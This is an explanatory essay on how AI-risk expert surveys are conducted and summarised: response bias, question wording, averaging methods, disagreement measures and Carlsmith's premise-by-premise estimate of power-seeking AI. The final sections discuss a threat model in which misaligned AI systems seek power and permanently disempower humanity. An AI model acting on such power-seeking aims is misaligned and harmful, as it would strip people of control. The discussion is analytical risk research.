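Grace and colleagues drew their list of about 20,000 names from five large AI conferences and one journal. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that these did not include two leading conferences on AI ethics. People who publish only there may care more about present-day harms such as discrimination, and including them might have lowered the estimates of extinction risk.

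There is some evidence that the choice of conferences makes little difference. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues used in 2023, and the 2023 respondents who had published at those two gave much the same answers as the whole sample. But all six venues are mainly technical, so this comparison doesn't settle Mitchell's objection.

O'Donovan and colleagues started from preprints instead. They collected 43,325 AI papers, found 165,226 authors and invited 99,516 of them at random. Their list includes scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study AI, so the two teams mean different groups by "AI researchers". Critics could also object that the organisers' own views shaped a hand-picked guest list, like the one for the Summit on Existential Security.

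### Who replies

Suppose 31 percent of a field is seriously worried about extinction, and a survey team invites 10,000 people from it. If 15 percent of the worried people reply and only 10 percent of the others do, the team will receive replies from about 465 worried people and 690 others, and will report that 40 percent of the field is worried.

Anyone who knows that worried people reply 1.5 times as often as others can correct for it. The observed odds of a respondent being worried are 40 to 60. Dividing the 40 by 1.5 gives 26.7 to 60, or 31 percent worried. With 1,155 replies, the random margin of error is about 3 points either way. Ten times as many replies would cut that to 1 point but would not reduce the 9-point error from unequal response.

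Without any assumption about who replies, a survey can only set outer limits on the share of people who hold a view. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, 44 of about 117 people replied, and about half of them (22) put the risk from misaligned AI at 30 percent or more. If none of the 73 people who didn't reply agreed, the true share was 22 out of 117, or 19 percent. If all of them agreed, it was 95 out of 117, or 81 percent. For a survey with a 15 percent response rate, where half the respondents agree, the range is 7.5 to 92.5 percent. The extremes are very unlikely, since they require everyone who didn't reply to take the same side, but the calculation shows how much any estimate depends on evidence about those people.

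In a reply to critics in October 2025, Grace called the AI author survey's 15 percent response rate typical or high for its kind and contrasted it with 4 percent for the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who put their own rate at 7.6 percent. Both figures for the London survey are correct, but they are based on different definitions of a response. Of the people invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire (7.6 percent), 5,318 finished it (5.3 percent), and 4,260 finished it and ticked the consent box (4.3 percent). Grace's 15 percent includes everyone who answered at least one question, while 14 percent of those invited reached the end. The fairest comparison is therefore between completion rates, which were 14 percent for the AI author survey and 5.3 percent for the London survey.

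Because 86 percent of the AI authors didn't respond, their reasons matter more than the response rate. Grace and colleagues tried to keep concern about AI from affecting who took part. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They also paid participants $50 and sent many reminders. Almost everyone who started the questionnaire finished it. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. During the 2022 survey, Grace also sent invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though this was not a careful experiment.

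The team also looked up many of the people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often than average, and those who did gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate.

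Grace accepts that safety researchers were probably more eager than others to answer. But only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would presumably say that. Even if everyone in that group gave an estimate above the median and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them would shift the median to about the 45th percentile of the existing answers, which Grace reports is still 5 percent.

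A milder bias across the whole field could distort the results more. Of the respondents who estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, 58 percent put it at 5 percent or more. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be just under half, and the true median would be below 5 percent. Grace's best evidence against such a bias is the 5 percent median among respondents who had barely thought about the subject, since they had little reason to take part out of concern.

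This check can't detect people who stayed away because they disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined to take part because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Tens of thousands of people were invited, so twelve explanations are too few to show how common that motive is.

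Mitchell, who ignored the invitation because it came from strangers, suspects that busy senior researchers are missing from the sample. This probably matters less, since senior and junior respondents gave similar estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Other critics distrust the survey because funders linked to effective altruism helped pay for it. Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents to reduce this bias, and that funding has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please its funders.

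### How people read the question

Dietterich also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. This is true of the question about long-run outcomes. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't require that assumption, and their medians were at least as high.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the organisers asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. One of the three versions of the question named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10 percent instead of 5. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because every catastrophe in which people lose control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI and so can't be more likely.

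The contradiction between the two medians is smaller than it looks. Of those who answered the question about control, 51 percent put the probability at 10 percent or more, compared with 47 percent of those who answered the general question. Because people favour round numbers, this 4-point difference was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent. With 661 and 1,321 respondents respectively, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

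O'Donovan and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Grace agrees that the answers aren't reliable forecasts, but thinks they are worth having. People often used to say that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses refute that. Governments also have to act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down. Half of the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation before the organisers mentioned extinction. The complaint about hidden disagreement is also overstated, since Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers as well as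 the medians.

Grace concedes that nobody knows how respondents divided their 5 percent between extinction and disempowerment. Some of their written comments suggest that they gave literal extinction the smaller share. Newspapers that reported a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the answers support.

The forecast for automating every occupation (2116) was much later than the forecast for automating every task (2047). An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. People who got the occupation version first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. The instructions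 also differed, since only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing the range of the middle half. Combining them is sensible if both questions are noisy measures of the same belief, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date isn't a forecast of either event.

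### How the format changes the number

Grace and colleagues also asked about dates in two formats. Half of the respondents saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and gave a date for each. Someone with settled views should give consistent answers in either format, but the group given dates reached a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task around 2057, 34 years ahead, while the group given probabilities reached it around 2040, 17 years ahead. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. Giving respondents dates also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

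The question format affects comparisons with other surveys. The Summit's organisers asked safety leaders for the year with a 50 percent chance of AGI, the format that produces earlier dates. Comparing the leaders' median of 2033 with the AI authors' 2040 instead of 2047 shrinks the gap from 14 years to 7.

The largest effect of question wording comes from a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants who estimated existential risk from AI as a percentage gave a median of 5 percent, or 1 in 20. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, their median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

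Grace and colleagues note that the experiment's respondents were college graduates from the general public, so it doesn't show that an AI researcher who answers 5 percent really believes the risk is closer to 1 in 15 million. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that researchers believe this. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many AI researchers answered 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if they meant it while those who answered 5 percent believed the risk was close to zero. The researchers who had thought most about the subject, and had probably come across other examples of rare events, also gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest.

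The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it seems, because the college graduates answered 5 percent in one format while similar people answered 1 in 15 million in the other. But the tiny number isn't necessarily what people believe either. The lightning example may have pulled their answers down, and the "1 in X" format can't express a probability between 50 and 100 percent if X is a whole number. Since the experimenters changed the examples and the format together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

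The experiment does show that people with no special knowledge can give the same 5 percent median as AI authors. For some people, 5 percent may just be a way of writing "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Repeating the experiment with AI authors would help settle this, but as of October 2025 Grace knew of no replication with any group. Estimates like the safety leaders' 25 percent are probably less sensitive to the question format, since "1 in 4" is easy to express in either one.

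### A vote share reported as a probability

Organisers can also misdescribe their own question. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first report from LEAP, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The report described the average expert as seeing a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, and a 28 percent chance that progress would be "slow". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the 23 percent as the odds that experts gave to the tech leaders' timeline.

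But the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to an election, in which a candidate forecast to get 55 percent of the vote might have a 70 or 90 percent chance of winning.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, illustrates the problem with a numerical example similar to this one. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, the expert still expects 20 percent to choose it, because people will judge the same events differently. The expected vote share is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent, while the single most likely vote share is 20 percent, because progress probably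 won't be rapid. An expert who answered with either figure would not be reporting the 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

An expected vote share can also be converted back into a probability of rapid progress. If *r* percent of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and *n* percent would choose it otherwise, an expected vote share of 23 percent implies a probability of (23 − *n*) / (*r* − *n*).

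| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The report's figure was right only if the experts expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, or if their other expectations happened to cancel out.

Bouchard raised the problem on 20 November, and titotal took it up with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

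Rewording the report couldn't fix the answers, because one superforecaster on the panel admitted reading the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Others may have made the same mistake or given their probability of rapid progress instead. The 23 percent figure is therefore probably a mixture of answers to different questions.

The institute asked about the panel's vote because the vote will be on record, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that a mistake about one question out of 18 didn't discredit the rest, and suggested asking for both a direct probability and a forecast that the organisers could score.

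Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. With no slower option, panellists may have treated that much progress as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If so, the answers reflect disagreement about what AI could do in 2025 as well as what it would do by 2030. The organisers didn't test a version with a slower option, so nobody can tell how much its absence mattered.

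In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80 percent. That answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. An expert could answer 80 percent because they are 80 percent sure that AGI will arrive and certain that most of the panel will recognise it, or because they are certain that AGI will arrive but only 80 percent sure that most of the panel will recognise it.

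## How is the amount of disagreement calculated?

Survey organisers have to summarise dozens of answers in a few figures, and their choice of figures can make the same group look united or divided. Most surveys report an average to represent the group's view. Some also report the dispersion, which is how far apart the answers are.

### Three kinds of average

Suppose three researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1, 25 and 90 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 25 percent, and the mean is 39 percent. Some forecasters prefer a third average, the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three answers become 1/99, 1/3 and 9. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives average odds of 0.31, which convert back to a probability of 0.31/1.31, or 24 percent.

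The median and the pooled odds are almost the same here, but only by chance. The next table shows what happens if the most optimistic or the most pessimistic researcher takes a more extreme view.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 25%, 90% | 25% | 39% | 24% |
| 0.01%, 25%, 90% | 25% | 38% | 6% |
| 1%, 25%, 99% | 25% | 42% | 41% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are. The mean gives a percentage point the same weight everywhere on the scale, so it hardly moves when an answer drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. Pooling odds gives equal ratios the same weight, so the same drop cuts the result by three-quarters.

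When people split 100 percent among several outcomes, only their mean answers are sure to add up to 100 percent. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. The means were 38.6, 47.4 and 14 percent, which add up to 100. The medians were 38.3, 50 and 10 percent, which add up to 98.3. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues, who run the LEAP panel, report means for questions of this type.

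One extreme answer can greatly distort the mean of a set of dates or quantities. If nine people expect AGI in 2035 and a tenth expects it in 3035, the mean is 2135, a century later than almost everyone's answer. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts had very fat tails, meaning huge errors were fairly common. Cooke's simulations show that averages of such numbers may never settle on a stable value, even as more people are asked. This is much less of a problem for the mean P(doom), because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 percent.

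### The argument over pooling odds

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against pooling odds by averaging their logarithms, which is the same as taking their geometric mean. In its example, three experts consider three events, exactly one of which will happen. Each expert gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Pooling the odds gives each event 32.5 percent, so the total is only about 97 percent. One reader suggested scaling up the results so that they total 100 percent. The author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

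The author also objects that a single unreliable person can have an unlimited effect on pooled odds, since one answer of 0 percent makes the result zero whatever everyone else thinks. And decisions depend on probabilities, so if one of two equally credible experts puts a risk at 10 percent and the other puts it near zero, it is worth taking the precautions that a risk of about 5 percent would justify, however close to zero the second estimate is.

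The best argument for pooling odds is that the result is the same whether researchers update on new evidence before or after their answers are combined. Suppose the three researchers who answered 1, 25 and 90 percent learn something that they all agree should triple the odds of catastrophe. If each updates first, their answers become 3, 50 and 96 percent, with a mean of 50 percent. Averaging the original answers and then tripling the odds gives 65 percent. Pooling the odds gives 48 percent in either order.

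Pooling odds also works well when people who give extreme answers know more. One reader of the essay simulated experts who followed the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. Those who had seen more tended to give more extreme probabilities, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. Readers also pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where medians and pooled odds have done better than means on yes-or-no questions.

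The mean is the right choice if one expert has a good model, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert it is. In other cases, no average is right. Suppose two experts start at 50 percent, study independent evidence and both end at 25 percent. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1. Together, the evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1, so the combined probability should be 10 percent, lower than either expert's answer.

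Safety researchers have mostly read the same arguments, so combining their answers as if they were independent would count the same evidence many times. The Metaculus results are also a weak guide to P(doom), because they come from questions whose answers are now known. If a survey reports the median, the mean and the full spread of answers, readers can at least see how much the choice of how to combine them matters.

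### Being unsure and being far apart

Suppose everyone in one group gives 2035 as their best guess for when AGI will arrive, but wouldn't be surprised by any date from 2028 to 2060. In a second group, half are sure it will arrive in 2030 and half are sure it will arrive in 2040. A survey that asked only for best guesses would find perfect agreement in the first group, but it wouldn't show how unsure that group is or how confident the second group is.

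Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If *T* is the date of AGI and *i* is a person chosen at random from the group, then

Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | *i*)] + Var(E[*T* | *i*])

In words, the total variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means.

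For example, one researcher might expect AGI in 2030 and another in 2040, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. Each has a variance of 4², or 16, so the average variance is 16. Their expected dates are both 5 years from the overall mean of 2035, so the variance of the means is 5², or 25. The total variance is therefore 41. Disagreement accounts for 25 of the 41, or 61 percent, and the researchers' own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

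The percentage can be misleading on its own. If both researchers become less sure and their standard deviations double to 8 years, the total rises to 64 + 25 = 89, and the share due to disagreement falls to 28 percent, even though their estimates are still ten years apart.

The law also applies to yes-or-no events, where an event with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For the answers of 1, 25 and 90 percent, the average individual variance is 0.096 and the variance of the three probabilities is 0.141, so disagreement makes up 60 percent of the total variance. If all three had answered 39 percent, the mean and total variance would have been the same, but there would have been no disagreement.

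A confidence interval around an average shows how precisely a study measured the average, not how much the experts disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the study of 272 international experts mentioned earlier, gives an average probability of 21.5 percent for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, with a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4. The experts' individual estimates could be much further apart. If 100 people had rated that risk, an interval of this width would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points.

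### What the expert panels show

LEAP's organisers can separate uncertainty from disagreement because they often ask each panellist for three forecasts: a central one, a low one that the panellist thinks has a 25 percent chance of being too high, and a high one with a 25 percent chance of being too low. For example, they asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of the central forecasts ran from 9 to 30 percent, which measures how much the experts disagreed. The median low forecast was 9 percent and the median high forecast was 28 percent, which measures how uncertain the typical expert was. Disagreement and uncertainty were therefore about equally large on this question.

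Across all the questions of this type in LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that 49 percent of the total variance came from uncertainty within individuals and 51 percent from disagreement between them. In the written comments, one expert was torn between thinking AI is overhyped and thinking that people underrate it because they believe intelligence is unique to humans. Two others disagreed with each other, one seeing a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI" and the other calling the rapid scenario "unhinged".

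These percentages are approximate because, to calculate a variance, the organisers had to fit a curve to each person's three figures and guess at the extremes, which affect the variance most. The questions were also about matters such as electricity use and new drugs, so the even split may not hold for questions about catastrophe.

Some of the measured disagreement may arise only because experts interpret a question differently. LEAP's organisers dropped a question about AI in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways. Partly to remove such misunderstandings, Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own over several rounds.

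Asking the same people again can show whether their differences last. The Forecasting Research Institute had 264 of LEAP's experts and superforecasters rate AI's likely effect on society a second time. Seventy-four percent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 percent rose by more than a point and 11 percent fell by more than a point. This suggests that the differences aren't just noise, but the evidence is weak because respondents could choose from only six of the scale's ten levels.

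Karger and colleagues split economists' disagreement about US economic growth into disagreement about how fast AI will advance and disagreement about what a given amount of progress will do to the economy. To make this possible, the economists forecast growth both overall and assuming rapid AI progress, and estimated how likely rapid progress was.

| Economists' forecasts | Each person's uncertainty | Disagreement about AI's effects | Disagreement about AI's progress |
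|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |

Uncertainty accounts for most of the variation here, whereas in LEAP the variation was split evenly between uncertainty and disagreement. One likely reason is that the organisers showed respondents the long historical record of economic growth, which kept the economists' central forecasts close together.

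Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects, whereas Cunningham had argued that such disputes are about AI's progress. Economists also disagree about progress, despite the tiny figures in the last column. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7 percent or less. This difference barely affects their growth forecasts. They expected rapid progress to add only about 1 percentage point to annual growth, so moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by roughly 0.1 points. The same difference would matter far more among people who think rapid progress could end in catastrophe.

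The method may also misclassify some disagreement. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists could both accept the rapid scenario while imagining different levels of AI ability, and the calculation would treat this difference as a disagreement about effects. It also combines slow and moderate progress into one category. The researchers had to exclude respondents whose own answers were inconsistent, including more than a tenth of the economists on certain questions.

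### When one average hides two camps

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 259 AI researchers rated whether developers should actively try to build AI that has subjective experience. The average was 0.06, almost exactly neutral, with a standard deviation of 1.26. Many quite different sets of answers could produce these figures. Here are two invented ones, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree):

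| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 10% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| One group | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% |

Both sets of answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.26, but nobody is neutral in the first set, while neutral is the most common answer in the second.

The simplest way to look for camps is to plot every answer, but the plot can mislead. People favour round numbers, which creates false peaks at 10 and 50 percent. Camps can also overlap too much to be visible. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped spreads of the same width produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The researchers who expect AGI in 2030 and 2040 are 2.5 standard deviations apart, so a curve combining their forecasts has two peaks. But the dip between the peaks is only about 13 percent deep, and a survey of a few dozen people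 from two such camps could easily miss it.

The bimodality coefficient can help show whether answers split into two camps. It is (*s*² + 1)/*k*, where *s* (skewness) measures how lopsided the answers are and *k* (kurtosis) depends on how heavy the tails are. An even spread scores about 0.56, and a higher score suggests a split. The two rows above score 0.64 and 0.49. However, a single lopsided group can also score highly, and P(doom) answers are usually lopsided.

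Answers to several questions are better evidence of camps than answers to one. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with certain others, they may belong to a camp. Field arrived at the "tool" and "agent" views of AI this way. Clustering software can sort people into groups, but many programs will find two groups in any data if told to look for two. A real division should show up again in a new sample.

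When the groups are known in advance, the law of total variance gives the share of the variance that comes from differences between them. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the same statement received an average rating of −0.35 from members of the public and 0.06 from AI researchers. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance in all the answers, so knowing which group a person belongs to barely helps predict their view.

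### What a percentage of agreement leaves out

Surveys with five-point scales often report only the share of people who agree. Suppose 60 percent of one group agree slightly with a pause in AI development and the rest are neutral, while in a second group 60 percent agree strongly and 40 percent disagree strongly. The reported figure would be 60 percent for both groups, even though only the second contains strong opponents of a pause.

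The percentage also doesn't show how many people are undecided. Karger and colleagues asked economists whether the United States should introduce a universal basic income of $1,000 a month. Of those asked, 37.4 percent said yes, 38.2 percent said no and about 24 percent were unsure. Those with an opinion were almost evenly split, but the 37.4 percent alone would suggest that most opposed it.

### What would count as consensus

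There is no standard threshold for consensus, so organisers should choose one before they see the answers. This table applies some possible thresholds to the estimates of extinction or permanent disempowerment risk that 59 safety leaders gave before the Summit on Existential Security.

| Measure | Consensus would require, for example | Summit answers | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the risk is at least 5% | 80% of respondents | 100% | Yes |
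| Agreement that the risk is at least 25% | 80% of respondents | Between 50% and about 75% | No |
| Range of the middle half | At most 10 points | 36 points | No |
| Standard deviation between people | At most 10 points | At least 17 points | No |
| Number of camps | One | Main peak in the twenties, long upper tail | Unclear |

(The minimum of 17 points follows from the survey's published mean, its lower quartile and the number of very high answers.)

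The share of variance due to disagreement is a poor test of consensus, because a group can lower it just by becoming less sure. A threshold tied to a decision is more useful. A government that would act on any risk of at least 5 percent could treat the Summit's attendees as unanimous, while one that would act only at 50 percent would find that most of their estimates were below its threshold.

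## What does splitting the risk argument into premises show?

Ana and Ben's three-step table in the first section is a small version of a method that some researchers have used. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. It splits one route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability.

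The premises are about "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people.

| By 2070… | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
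| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
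| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the premises above it. Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5 is the chance that AI will disempower humanity if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The overall chance of disempowerment is about 5 percent on these numbers. Carlsmith thought things would look dire by the time of such damage, but that people might still respond effectively.

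In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely.

### Where the reviewers differed

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review a draft and give their own probabilities. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked only for a loose sense of their views. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the reviews whose writers agreed to publication, 12 of them by July 2023.

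Four of the reviewers were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The others included Nate Soares of MIRI, Neel Nanda, the governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked together on the forecasting scenario "AI 2027". A software engineer and an academic computer scientist reviewed anonymously. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million (Thorstad), to more than 77 percent (Soares). Half gave 2 percent or less.

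Thorstad's estimate is tiny mostly because it gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1 percent and premise 5 a probability of 0.5 percent. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power. Thorstad's later paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to mathematical attempts to supply one.

Thorstad and the computer scientist both gave figures close to zero, and Soares used fewer premises. The other nine reviewers disagreed most about premises 1, 3, 4 and 5. For premise 4, for example, their answers ranged from 10 to 95 percent. They were closer together on incentives, where all their answers were between 50 and 90 percent.

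Because the model multiplies its inputs, the ratio between two people's overall estimates is the product of the ratios for each premise. Here are Garfinkel and Lifland:

| Premise | Garfinkel | Lifland | Lifland's figure divided by Garfinkel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 30% | 65% | 2.2 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
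| 5. Disempowerment | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 1.3 |
| **Overall** | **0.4%** | **30%** | **About 74** |

Garfinkel and Lifland differ most on how hard alignment is. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI systems that don't seek power. Using Lifland's figure for this premise alone would raise Garfinkel's overall estimate from 0.4 to 2 percent. Also using Lifland's figures for premises 1 and 5 would raise it to about 12 percent.

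The breakdown can also show that two people reached similar totals for different reasons, as Ana and Ben did in January. Leopold Aschenbrenner's overall estimate was 0.5 percent, almost the same as Garfinkel's. But Aschenbrenner gave alignment difficulty 40 percent, as Carlsmith did, and was optimistic about later steps. Aschenbrenner expected that people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, and thought that any they failed to correct might have values only subtly different from ours, or even better ones.

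### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters about the premises. The forecasters first answered alone, then worked as a team and could challenge one another. In May 2023, their median answers for the six premises were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent.

The superforecasters gave higher odds than Carlsmith that people would build powerful systems that are hard to align, but much lower odds that those systems would then do great harm. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 25 percent.

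Carlsmith thought the superforecasters' 40 percent for premise 6 largely reflected a view about ethics, since the premise depends on how bad a future run by AI systems would be. But premise 6 explains little of the gap between the overall estimates, because replacing the 40 percent with Carlsmith's 95 raises the product of the superforecasters' answers only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. The main disagreement is over premise 5, to which the superforecasters gave 5 percent and Carlsmith 40. In Field's survey, safety researchers and other AI experts similarly differed sharply over the off switch.

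### Do long chains make the answer too small?

The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the premises. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median for the whole argument. But critics of Carlsmith's method think that estimating a long chain of steps tends to produce too low a figure.

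Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent probability, and concluded that Trump had about a 2 percent chance. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

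According to Yudkowsky, people make three mistakes with such chains. They fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages happened, forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent.

The first mistake can have a large effect. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be good or bad at handling dangerous technology. If it is good, each of three steps towards disaster has a 10 percent chance, and if it is bad, each has a 90 percent chance. Each step has a 50 percent chance on average, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 percent. But the chance of all three steps happening is 36.5 percent, because if the first step happens, humanity is probably bad at handling the technology, which makes the later steps more likely. The correct probabilities to multiply are 50, 82 and 89 percent, where the second and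 third assume that the earlier steps have happened.

Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith's numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will give the conclusion a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5 percent, which lies between the two, mostly reflects this habit.

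Carlsmith anticipated the objection and included a three-premise version with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also multiply to about 5 percent. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep the answers consistent. A better reply is that some outcomes require several separate things to happen. It makes sense to multiply when estimating the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Someone who estimates such an outcome in one go can overlook how much it requires.

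Carlsmith also doubted that the premises are as closely linked as Soares thought. The difficulty of alignment, for instance, seems to have little to do with how competently governments respond. Carlsmith did accept that premises 4 and 5 might be more closely linked than the original numbers implied.

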